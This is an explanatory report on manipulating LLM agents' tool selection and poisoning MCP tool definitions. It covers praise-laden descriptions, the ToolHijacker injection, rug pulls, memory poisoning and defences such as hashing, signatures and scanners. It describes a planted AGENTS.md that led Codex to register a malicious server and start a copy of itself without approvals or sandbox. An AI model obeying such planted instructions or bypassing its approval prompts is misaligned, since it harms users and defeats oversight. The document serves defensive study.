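Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested pairs of tools that did exactly the same thing. They took 258 cases from a public benchmark of function calling, each with a user's question and the one tool needed to answer it. They then added a copy of the tool with an edited description and ran each pair in both orders, which made 516 cases. Their measure for each tool was:

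**correct usage rate = cases with at least one correct call to the tool and no incorrect call to it ÷ all cases**

A call is correct if its arguments are right. A model may call both tools in the same case, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

The researchers had to test both orders because models favour a position in the list. When the tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first one correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the rates were 76.7% and 0%. If the researchers had tested only one order, they could easily have mistaken this preference for an effect of the wording.

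Names may explain part of the order effect. The two tools' names differed only in a final 1 or 2, which a model might read as a ranking. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test that balanced the order, and Qwen2.5-7B still chose the tool numbered 1 in 72.6% of cases.

The most effective single edit was a sentence that claimed the tool was superior and asked for priority. With it, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 404 of 516 cases (78.3%) and the original in 54 (10.5%), a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. It used at least one of the two tools correctly in 407 cases, and only the original correctly in three. Users would have had little reason to notice the preference, because both tools gave the same answers.

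| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1, edited to original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited to original |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of superiority and priority | 7.5 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| Claim that the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Longer text | 1.3 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| Usage example | 1.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Professional tone | 1.1 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| Added translation | 1.0 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
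| Several edits combined | 12.2 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 |

Faghih and colleagues then compared the edits with one another on ten models, using 1,316 cases. The claim of superiority and priority worked on all ten, to different degrees. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, given the edited and original descriptions, used the edited tool correctly in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. For ToolACE-2-8B, a small model built for tool use, the rates were 65.1% and 18.9%. Combining edits didn't always help. On o4-mini, the combined description beat the original by only 45.4% to 37.8%, a much smaller margin than for the single-sentence claim.

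Most of the ten models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and every test offered only two tools. When Sneh and colleagues recreated the experiment, the edited descriptions had a smaller advantage, at most about 6.5 to 1.

### Uneven choices without any manipulation

Models also choose unevenly between tools whose providers have made no attempt to influence them. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools from a commercial marketplace and gave seven models 100 requests per group. They repeated each request five times, so that every tool came first once. To measure how far the choices were from an even split among K tools, they used:

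**δ = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|**

Pᵢ is the share of choices that tool i receives. If one of five weather tools gets 60% and the others 10% each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.4, meaning that 40% of the choices would have to move to other tools to make the split even. The seven models' averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The same measure applied to list positions ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, and position tended to matter more when no tool in the group stood out.

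The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. Promotional wording had little consistent influence, which seems to contradict Faghih and colleagues. But Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 existing tools that differed in many ways, and the features they measured explained less than 40% of the variation, so an experiment that changes only one sentence is better evidence of that sentence's effect.

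Some preferences come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model further on text about a single language-detection tool, and the share of cases in which the model chose that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A provider that many websites write about may therefore have an advantage that no change to the tool definitions would remove.

### Does praise still work on models from 2026?

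In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether adding praise to a tool's description made GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini choose that tool more often. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The model had to choose one of two tools, and each pair appeared in both orders. The praise contained no numbers and did not mention capabilities, and neutral filler kept the descriptions equally long. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. In applications that Wang held back until the analysis was final, the gains were 35 and 31 points.

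Checkable facts had no special advantage. A specification such as the resolution of a weather forecast raised nano's share by 28 points, compared with 31 points for a single superlative.

Praise was most harmful when it drew the model to a tool that couldn't do the job. This happened when a tool's numerical limit was too low, but never when the tool lacked the required region or language. Nano chose a tool with too low a limit in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. In one task, the user had a 300 MB file, and the two tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Mini made fewer of these mistakes, but praise raised its rate from zero to 21%.

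In Wang's earlier exploratory experiments, all five models tested preferred a listing with sales language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 68% of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 95%, where 50% would mean no preference. These listings were also longer and hinted at better capabilities, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the praise. In a list of five tools, Claude chose the promoted one 47% of the time, while three other models chose it every time.

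List order still affected tool choice in 2026, but the direction varied between models. With identical listings, both GPT-5.4 models favoured the first tool over the second by 72 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second position, choosing the first of two neutral listings in only 21% of trials.

The main results come from two small models, and Wang calls the results provisional because independent raters had not yet checked the phrases. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, which may compare numerical limits more reliably. But greater ability alone might not remove the effect when two tools are equally good, because there is no right answer.

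### Getting found, then getting chosen

With deferred loading, a provider has to succeed at two stages:

**P(chosen) = P(found) × P(chosen, if found)**

The first stage, search, eliminates nearly every tool. In a *SkillSeek* (2026) experiment, the agent searched a marketplace pool of about 34,000 skills and saw five at a time. If the search ranks descriptions by their similarity to the request, praise in a tool's description does little to help it at this stage. Common search terms help more, and *MCP-38* classifies overloading a description with such terms as a form of preference manipulation, alongside claims meant to sway the model.

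Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built ToolHijacker, an attack on both stages. The attacker can publish one tool and knows what kind of task to capture, such as weather questions. The attacker can't see the other tools or the users' exact requests, and can't inspect or send test queries to the search program or the model.

In a library of 9,650 legitimate tools, the malicious tool was among the top five search results for 95% to 97% of requests, depending on the version of the attack. Eight models then chose it for 70% to 96% of requests. With one version, the search found the tool for 95.14% of requests and GPT-4o chose it for 85.14%, which is about 89% of the requests where the search had found it.

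Simpler attacks, which only told the model to pick the tool, succeeded against GPT-4o for at most 32% of requests, largely because the search seldom returned their tools. Shi and colleagues class ToolHijacker as prompt injection, so it does more than praise the tool. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model may reject the attacker's tool. But the search stage doesn't depend on the model's resistance, so that tool can still take one of the five places from a legitimate one.

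### Where does good documentation end?

Models also choose a tool more often when its description is good, as they should. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected ten groups of five real MCP servers with equivalent functions. In each group they rewrote one server's descriptions to be accurate, complete and concise, and left the other four alone. GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server for 72% of requests, ranging from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. The study compares this with an even split of 20%, but models rarely split their choices evenly even before any rewriting, so the gain from rewriting is uncertain.

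Many providers could make such improvements. Among 10,831 servers, the researchers found 3,449 cases in which a description gave an argument the wrong meaning and 3,093 in which it left out what the tool returns. About 73% of the servers had tool names that other servers also used. Correcting these faults helps both the model and the provider.

A tool description can be true and still manipulate the model's choice. For example, a provider can truthfully say that its tool is actively maintained. That claim made GPT-4.1 four times as likely to use the tool correctly as an identical rival, although it made no difference to the answer. Both documentation and manipulation can also include instructions. Under the standard in *From Docs to Descriptions*, descriptions should state explicitly when the model should prefer a tool, and a request to prioritize the tool at every opportunity is an extreme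 version of such an instruction.

A more useful test is whether the model would choose better if every provider added the same kind of information. If all five weather tools stated their coverage and forecast range, the model could match them to a request for a ten-day forecast for Nairobi, whereas describing them all as world-class would give it no new basis for choosing.

Wang describes the second case as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off when all do it. For nano, stacked praise multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 23. With two equal tools, a provider who praises alone would therefore receive 23 ÷ 24, or about 96% of the calls, instead of 50%. If the rival does the same, both return to 50% and have spent effort on the writing. Neither can then safely stop, because its share would fall to about 4%. If the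 measured effect carries over to real registries, appeals for restraint are therefore unlikely to work.

### The commercial motive

A provider can profit from being chosen without stealing anything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, consider a provider who publishes an MCP server and words its definitions to attract calls. The provider earns usage fees or, if the server is free, advertising income. They estimate, from assumed usage and prices, that such manipulation could bring in more than $200,000 a year from web-search servers alone.

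Advertising in tool results already exists, but it is rare. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP endpoints for *Ads for Agents* (2026) and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. Of these, 226 returned advertisements in response to the researchers' queries. Only 9.3% of the advertisements were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. The true number of endpoints with advertising is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't examine those that required a login.

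A server can show these advertisements only in its results, after the model has called it. That gives its operator a reason to seek more calls, though the census didn't test whether operators manipulate their tools' descriptions. Operators also adapt advertisements to the request. When the researchers added an intention to buy, the same tools often returned different paid links, but their disclosures stayed the same.

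Providers can refine a tool's wording much as websites refine their pages for search engines. In Sneh and colleagues' attack, the provider sees how often agents choose its tool, the competing definitions and some sample requests. Revising the tool's name and description raised its average share of selections among five tools from about 20% to between 34% and 82%, depending on the model. With DeepSeek's model, the share still reached about 60% when the provider saw only its own usage figures.

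### Other grounds for choosing a tool

Faghih and colleagues doubt that training models to ignore promotional wording would solve the problem, because a tool's description need not match what the tool does. They propose giving models a record of each tool's past behaviour, collected from other agents by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. Such a record could show that a weather tool often fails, which would not appear in the tool's description.

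The record would have to measure results and not just popularity. *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that public skill marketplaces already rank by relevance or popularity. If clever wording gets a tool more calls, a popularity ranking then favors that tool, which can lead to still more calls. A provider could also run its own agents to generate calls or easy successes. Success rates are harder to fake if the third party knows who submits the reports, but then it must collect information about what agents do for their users. New tools would start with no record, however good they were.

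Independent ratings can influence models. In Wang's exploratory tests, star ratings reduced the promoted tool's share by 13 to 42 points in all five models. But this gives providers a reason to fake ratings. They could buy reviews, create false accounts, or write a rating into their own tool's description. Wang found that invented statistics and endorsements influenced models about as much as plain praise, so we can't rely on a model to tell a real rating from a made-up one. The host would need to put ratings in a field that providers can't edit.

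Registries could also replace prose with structured fields for capabilities and limits. With fields and no sales text, nano chose the capable tool in 88% of the trials with numerical limits, compared with 49% when it read prose with praise for the weaker tool. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) represents each tool by the information it requires and produces, so that a program can filter out tools that don't help with the next step. A provider can still enter a false limit or list an output that the tool doesn't produce. Fields make such claims easier to test, but someone has to run the tests. Fields also give a model no basis for choosing between two weather tools with the same entries.

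Another option is to have a model rewrite the descriptions in neutral language before the agent chooses a tool. When Sneh and colleagues tried this, Grok 3 Mini went from choosing a tool with a fixed promotional text 89% of the time to 23%, close to an even share. Rewriting worked less well against wording refined through repeated trials. DeepSeek still chose the tool with that wording 49% of the time, down from 82%. Claims that sound factual can survive a rewrite because the rewriting model has no way to check them.

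Labeling a paid placement "Sponsored" lowered the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models Wang tested. A general warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only Claude Sonnet 4.6. Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a label to each advertisement in an MCP result, which the host could show to the user regardless of what the model writes. Both kinds of label depend on the provider's honesty unless someone checks them against the links and payments.

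Blankenstein and colleagues remove the preference by choosing tools at random. A small model lists the tools that can handle the request, and a program then picks one with equal probability. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Praise has no effect on the draw, but a provider can enter more than once. If one provider registers six copies of its weather tool and other providers register four weather tools in total, the first provider receives 60% of the calls. A random draw also gives a slow or expensive tool as many calls as a good one, so it suits only interchangeable tools.

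## What happens when a tool definition changes after approval or persists across sessions?

In a rug pull, a tool definition changes after the user approves it and before the model uses it. Invariant Labs described rug pulls in April 2025 and compared them to a known problem with package indexes such as PyPI, the public store of Python code, where an author can publish harmless code and make it harmful later. The change is even harder to notice with a remote MCP server, because users install nothing when the operator rewrites a description.

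### A rug pull from approval to next use

Suppose a user who already has an email server connects a weather server on Monday.

1. **Approval.** The host shows the user `get_weather`, and the user approves it. The host records the approval under the server's name.
2. **Change.** On Thursday, the weather server's operator adds an instruction about the email tool to the description. The host still has its stored copy, so the model keeps reading the approved text.
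3. **Refresh.** The host fetches the list again when its copy goes stale. It finds the server's name among the approved ones, so it accepts the new description without asking.
4. **Next use.** On Friday, the user asks the agent to email a colleague. The model reads the new description along with the request and may send the email to the wrong address, although nobody has called the weather tool since the change.

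The operator can then restore the old description. Someone who inspects the server afterward would find exactly the text the user approved, so an investigation depends on whether the host recorded what the model read.

MCP has a notification for changes to a server's tools. This is the complete message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed"
}
```

The Model Context Protocol notification that a server's tool list has changed doesn't identify the changed tool or include the old or new text, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the earlier version. The protocol doesn't require the client to tell the user about the change. It only recommends that servers send the notification, even if they have declared support for it. An accurate notification can also speed up a rug pull, in which a server makes a tool's definition harmful after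 the user has approved it, because a client that refreshes automatically will give the model the harmful text sooner.

The specification forbids servers from changing their tools as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. That seems to rule out a server that swaps a tool's description after a certain number of uses, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. But a tool list may legitimately change over time, and a client can't tell what caused a particular change.

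### How often do servers change?

Changes are common, and most are probably harmless. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared the published versions of servers in the official MCP registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review at installation was often out of date the same day.

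These percentages leave out servers with only one version. Of all 21,643 servers in the registry, about 21% had changed. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found a similar share, 19.1%, with 11.9% changing within 30 days. About three quarters of servers never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

Both studies examined registry records, which don't include tool definitions. The description that Bharti tracked is a summary of at most 100 characters, and only 3.3% of servers changed theirs within 30 days. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the tools themselves and found that in the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of a server's original tools and removed another 22.1%. The registry keeps no history of tool definitions, so a user can't use it to check whether one has changed since approval.

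### Server entries that outlast a session

A host finds its servers through a configuration file. For a local server, the entry contains a name and the command that starts the server, and it applies until someone removes it.

In July 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found a flaw in how the Cursor editor handled approval of these entries. Cursor asked the user to approve a new entry but tied the approval to its name. If someone later changed the command under that name, Cursor ran the new command without asking (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025, *CVE-2025-54136*). The file could be part of a shared code repository, so anyone able to edit the repository could run a program on a colleague's computer each time the colleague opened the project.

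The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 7.2 out of 10. Cursor released a fix 13 days after Check Point's report, and any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. According to the security company Tenable, nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure. The flaw concerned the command that starts a server, not the tool definitions, but as in the weather example, it arose because the approval covered a name and the content under that name could change.

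An agent can also add a harmful entry to its own tool settings. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026) describes a malicious file called `AGENTS.md` in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents read files with this name as instructions for the project they are working on. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the file instructed OpenAI's Codex to register a tool server whose start command would install a known malicious package. Forever Security's software stopped the installation before any code ran.

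The company then tested the file on an isolated machine, mostly with a harmless program in place of the package, and Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. Markovic (2026) points out in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that the changed settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. Deleting the instruction file would not help, because the changed settings are in a different file.

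Claude Code was harder to mislead. The researchers wrote a different file that led it to redirect its requests, together with the user's login token, to another server in about half of the tests. All these figures come from Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents. The company showed that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, but it doesn't know how the customer's file got there.

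Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. That is a fair defence of reading the file, but a weaker defence of changing settings for the whole computer, which instructions for one project rarely need to do. A host could require the user's approval for such a change. Claude Code normally asks first, and Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, credits this prompt with stopping the attack in half of the tests. The prompt is only a safeguard if the agent can't switch it off. In the Codex tests, the agent started a second copy of itself without the usual approvals and sandbox.

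Cornelißen advises users who find an unknown server entry to remove it and renew the agent's credentials. Starting agents only in known project folders makes such entries less likely.

### Caches, skills and stored memories

A shared cache can also keep a harmful definition in use after the operator has corrected it, but only until the cached copy expires. A skill file does not expire, and an instruction in it can affect tool choices each time the skill loads. Google Cloud warns that coding agents may carry out instructions from a project's files that the developer has not reviewed.

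Long-term memory is harder to inspect because the agent writes many of the entries itself and retrieves only some of them for each task. *MemMorph* (2026) presents an attack that changes an agent's choice of tools by adding a few false records to its memory, without altering the tool definitions. The attack worked with three kinds of memory system and against three defences. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another attack in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments. The false memory could come from a web page that the agent had summarised days or weeks earlier.

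An attack through memory has to succeed at three stages:

**P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)**

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured these stages. ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. In tests of agents' actions, the agents retrieved the memory for 94% to 98% of related tasks, but for only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Over all three stages, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. A false note about a weather tool would therefore matter mostly when the user asks about the weather, whereas a poisoned definition in the context window can affect any task.

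Correct memories can protect an agent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested whether planted records led a Llama model to use the wrong patient's ID. This happened in 53% of cases when the researchers cleared the memory between attacks, and in none when the memory already held correct examples, even though the model still accepted the planted records. An agent with little stored history may therefore be more exposed. The models tested are old, and results for one memory system may not apply to another. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compared several systems over multiple sessions and found large differences in how often poisoning succeeded, but no system was immune.

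### Pinning an approved definition

*Pinning* means recording the approved definition and refusing or flagging any change. The host usually records a hash of the text. In practice, changing even one character produces a different hash. The rule is:

**load d only if H(d) = h**

H is the hash function, d is the definition the server sends now, and h is the hash that the host stored at approval. For the weather tool, the check might run as follows, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

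| Day | Description the server sends | Hash | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Get current weather information for a location | `a41f` | Asks the user, then stores the hash |
| Tuesday | The same text | `a41f` | Loads the definition |
| Thursday | The same text plus an instruction about email | `7c02` | Withholds the definition and asks again |

The host can't reconstruct the old text from its hash, so it should also keep the text. It can then show the user which words changed, which is much easier to judge than a whole definition.

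The comparison has to happen before the definition enters the context window, because a poisoned description can affect other tools even if the tool it describes is never called. The hash should cover the whole definition, because a hash of only the description would miss an instruction in an argument's name, like the one Kosman tested. A tool that an approved server adds later has no stored hash, so the host should ask the user about it as it would about any new tool.

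An early pinning tool, described in Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), hashed tool descriptions and reported changes. It ran only when the user started it, so a harmful description could be in use between scans. Bharti calculated that rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch only about 20% of the description changes among servers already in the registry, and none among new arrivals. Comparing hashes at every load doesn't require predicting which servers will change.

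Small differences in formatting can cause false alarms. One of Bharti's checks wrongly reported 34 of 781 descriptions as changed because it hashed the raw text, while the stored hashes came from text with surrounding spaces removed. A host can avoid this by converting every definition to a standard form before comparing it, such as by putting the fields in a fixed order. Cursor's fix is stricter and asks about every difference.

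### Signed definitions

A hash shows that a definition has changed, but it doesn't show who wrote it. A malicious server could copy the name and description of a well-known weather tool, and a host that had never seen the original would have nothing to compare the copy with. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose to solve this with digital signatures. ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, is an extension to MCP that works like this:

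1. The provider writes the definition, including a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and signs it with a private key that only the provider has.
2. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key. If the check fails, the client can hide the tool, warn the user or block calls to it.
3. The user approves the tool and its permissions, and the client stores the version number and a hash of the definition.
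4. When the client receives the definition again, it repeats the check. If the version is new, or the content has changed under the same version number, the client asks the user again.

The signature would also no longer match if a gateway altered the description on its way to the client. This check works even on the user's first connection, when pinning alone has no stored hash to compare.

This protection fails if someone steals a provider's private key, because they can then sign harmful definitions in the provider's name. The client also needs a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to which provider. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that keys could come with the host application or from a trusted registry. The signature on an older definition stays valid even after the provider corrects a mistake in a newer version. ETDI lets each client decide whether to allow, warn about or block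 older versions.

ETDI remains a proposal. The July 2026 specification doesn't list a signature as part of a tool definition, so a client that required one would reject nearly every current server.

### When the hash matches and the tool is still harmful

A pin preserves whatever the user approved, so its protection is only as good as the first review. If the weather tool's description already contained a hidden instruction on Monday, its hash will still match every day after that. A signature doesn't help either, because a malicious provider can sign a malicious description.

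A server can also change what a tool does without changing the tool's definition. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a wallpaper tool that later starts to search the user's documents for financial information and upload it, still under its old version number. Their proposal, ETDI, would have trouble stopping this tool, because it requires a new version for any change in function, but only the provider knows whether the function has changed. A definition can include a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool, but that description need not change when the tool starts uploading the user's information.

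*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 tools from 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the software versions were fixed. The changes may not have been malicious, but neither a version number nor a hash of the definition would have revealed them.

ProbeID checks behaviour directly. When the host first accepts a tool, it records the tool's answers to a set of test inputs. Later it sends a secret random selection of m of these inputs again and calculates:

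**average difference = (1/m) × Σ difference(new answer, recorded answer)**

Each difference lies between 0, for identical answers, and 1. The host refuses the tool if the average difference is above a set limit. When the test inputs could reveal the change, an exact comparison with at least 64 inputs rejected every replacement tool. Two altered tools always passed because none of the inputs triggered the changed behaviour. In a trial with a working agent, the check reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 to 9 out of 16.

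A calculator suits this method because 2 + 2 always has the same answer. A weather tool is harder to test, since its answers should change from day to day, and testing an email tool could mean sending real emails. The method also only compares answers, so a tool that secretly starts storing users' data would still pass every test.

Pinning also burdens users, because honest developers change their definitions too. In Bharti's study, 11.9% of registry records changed within 30 days. If tool definitions change about as often, and the changes are independent, a user with ten servers would have a 72% chance of at least one new approval request each month. Nearly all of these requests would concern harmless updates, and users who see many of them may stop reading them. A company can reduce the burden by having one person review each change for everyone. Individual users could let the host automatically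 accept signed updates from a few providers, but they would have no protection if one of those providers turned malicious or lost control of its signing key.

Refusing an update also has risks. A remote server may no longer accept calls that follow the old definition, and an old version of a local server keeps its known security flaws. Some agents already install outdated software without any pinning. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned servers they know from their training data, whose serious flaws remain unfixed. The definition of such a server may never change, so its hash would match at every check.

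## Can harmful tool definitions be found by inspecting them?

Pinning depends on a good first review of the definition. A person can read it, a program can search it for suspicious patterns, a language model can classify it, or a checker can compare it with the tool's code.

| Inspection | What it examines | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | The text the host displays | Anything the host leaves out, and usually the tool's code |
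| Pattern rules | Particular words, characters and lengths | Harmful text in a form the rules don't cover, and the tool's code |
| A model as classifier | The meaning of the definition | The tool's code |
| Comparison with code | The definition and the source code | Code that a remote server's operator keeps private |

All four miss later changes to the definition, and none can examine text that the tool has yet to return.

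### Human review

A person who reads a tool's definition can judge whether an instruction in it, such as one to copy every email to an archive, fits the tool's purpose. But some hosts don't display the definition. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) compared four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and found two styles of display. A simple display shows little more than the server's name, its connection status and an on/off switch, so users who want to review a definition have to find it elsewhere, for instance in the server's source code. A complete display lists every tool with its description and arguments.

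Even if the definitions are displayed in full, there may be too much to read. In Anthropic's example of five servers, the definitions total about 55,000 tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 41,000 words, or nearly three hours of reading.

Some characters are invisible on screen, so a reviewer can read a whole description and miss text that reaches the model. This may matter little at present, because attacks that relied on Unicode encoding failed in all 209 valid runs of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Visible text can be harder to judge. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) reports that natural-sounding manipulative descriptions have passed both automated detectors and human readers.

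### Pattern rules

A pattern scanner searches definitions for fixed warning signs, such as a command followed by a web address. It is fast, uses little compute, and always produces the same result for the same text.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner with three checks. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on their 125 harmless descriptions. The scanner rejected a scenario if it flagged any of the scenario's descriptions.

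| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that looks like an instruction | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

Only 26 of the scenarios placed the harmful text in the description field, so a scanner that reads only descriptions could not have caught them all. It also missed at least six of those 26, including some that were in another language or read like a statement of policy.

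The 44.4% figure also counts every scenario equally, although some attacks succeed much more often than others. The scanner missed the attack with the highest success rate, 51.9%, which works through a tool's arguments. It also missed one that succeeded only 3.8% of the time. The share of scenarios rejected is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the scanner would prevent.

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool on the same server. The length check caught no attack that the instruction check had missed, and it flagged three harmless descriptions. Anthropic advises developers to write at least three or four sentences for each tool, so a 500-character limit would flag some descriptions that follow that advice.

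A clean result from a public scanner is weak evidence that a tool definition is safe, because attackers can run the scanner on their own text before they publish it. Adding rules for the wordings the scanner missed would not prevent this.

### How many alarms are real?

A scanner's usefulness depends on how common harmful definitions are. If p is the share of definitions that are harmful, d the share of those that the scanner detects and f the share of harmless definitions that it wrongly flags, then:

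**share of alarms that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 definitions is harmful. With a detection rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 7.2%, the scanner would sort 10,000 definitions as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Harmless | 713 | 9,187 | 9,900 |
| Total | 757 | 9,243 | 10,000 |

Only 44 of the 757 alarms, or about 6%, are real. If 1 in 1,000 definitions were harmful, about 0.6% of alarms would be real. At the original rate of 1 in 100, half of the alarms would be real only if the scanner wrongly flagged about 0.44% of harmless definitions, roughly a sixteenth of its measured false-alarm rate.

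The scanner would still save reviewers some work, because they would find one harmful definition for every 17 alarms they checked, compared with one for every 100 definitions picked at random. The scanner may be worthwhile for a directory, which can check each alarm once for all its users. An individual with the 58 tools in Anthropic's example would see about four false alarms and might soon ignore every alarm.

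Scanners also raise many false alarms in small tests on real servers. In April 2026, AppSec Santa ran two open-source scanners on 33 servers with 433 tools. Pattern rules raised 27 alarms, and the tester judged six to be genuine concerns, so about 78% were false. Searches for flaws in server code have a similar problem. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search the code of more than 19,000 MCP servers, and only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it identified were exploitable.

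### A language model as classifier

A language model can recognise a suspicious instruction whose wording matches no existing rule. It still has to distinguish harmful instructions from the many legitimate ones in good documentation.

*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) tested several detectors on 377 poisoned tools and 126 harmless ones. The detectors in the table below read only the tools' descriptions.

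| Detector | Poisoned tools missed | Harmless tools flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel, large version | 75.1% | 0.8% |
| DataSentinel, small version | 65.3% | 14.3% |
| PromptArmor | 60.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked directly | 0% | 91.3% |

The perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It missed every poisoned tool because the harmful instructions were in fluent English. DataSentinel gives a model a secret string to repeat and checks whether the suspect text stops the model from repeating it. Most of the harmful instructions read like ordinary usage notes and did not stop the model. PromptArmor asks a model to find and remove injected instructions.

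Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, found all the poisoned tools by flagging nearly every tool. Its accuracy was 77.1%, but a detector that flagged every tool would have scored 75%, because three quarters of the tools in the test were poisoned. If 1 definition in 100 were harmful, as assumed earlier, about 1% of the tools Qwen3-8B flagged would be harmful. For PromptArmor, the share would be about 20%, although its low false alarm rate is based on just two wrongly flagged tools.

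These results probably understate what current models can do. Researchers designed most of these detectors for other kinds of text, and the two simplest ones used small or old models. Some newer models refuse to follow poisoned descriptions when they work as agents, so they might also be better classifiers. But a classifier has to read the suspect text, which may influence its answer. It also can't detect a misleading description that contains no suspicious instruction, such as the one for the weather tool that secretly stores locations.

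### Comparing a description with the tool's code

A checker with access to the code can test whether the tool does what its description promises. The method that Song and colleagues propose has two steps:

1. A language model reads the tool's name and code, including any helper functions, and summarises what the code does. It doesn't see the description at this point.
2. The model compares the description with the summary and decides whether they match. If the description asks for an action that the code doesn't support, the method classifies the tool as poisoned.

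To make the 377 poisoned tools, the researchers inserted harmful instructions from existing benchmarks into harmless descriptions and left the code unchanged. For example, a calculator's code might only add numbers, while its description also included an instruction to read a file. The model's summary of the code would not mention the file, so it would not match the description.

With Qwen3-14B as the checking model, the method classified 93.8% of the 503 tools correctly. It missed 3.5% of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. Accuracy varied widely with other checking models, from 92.1% with Qwen3-8B and 88.3% with Phi-4 to 53.7% with Mistral-7B and 23.1% with Vicuna-7B, an old model that often failed to produce a usable answer.

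Song and colleagues inspected Qwen3-14B's 31 errors by hand and counted 15 false alarms and 16 missed attacks, slightly different from the numbers their published rates imply. In 14 of the false alarms, the tool's code did less than its description claimed because the benchmark only simulated the tool's function. In 14 of the missed attacks, the model overlooked the harmful instruction. In the other two, the instruction disrupted the model itself, which then failed to answer in the required format.

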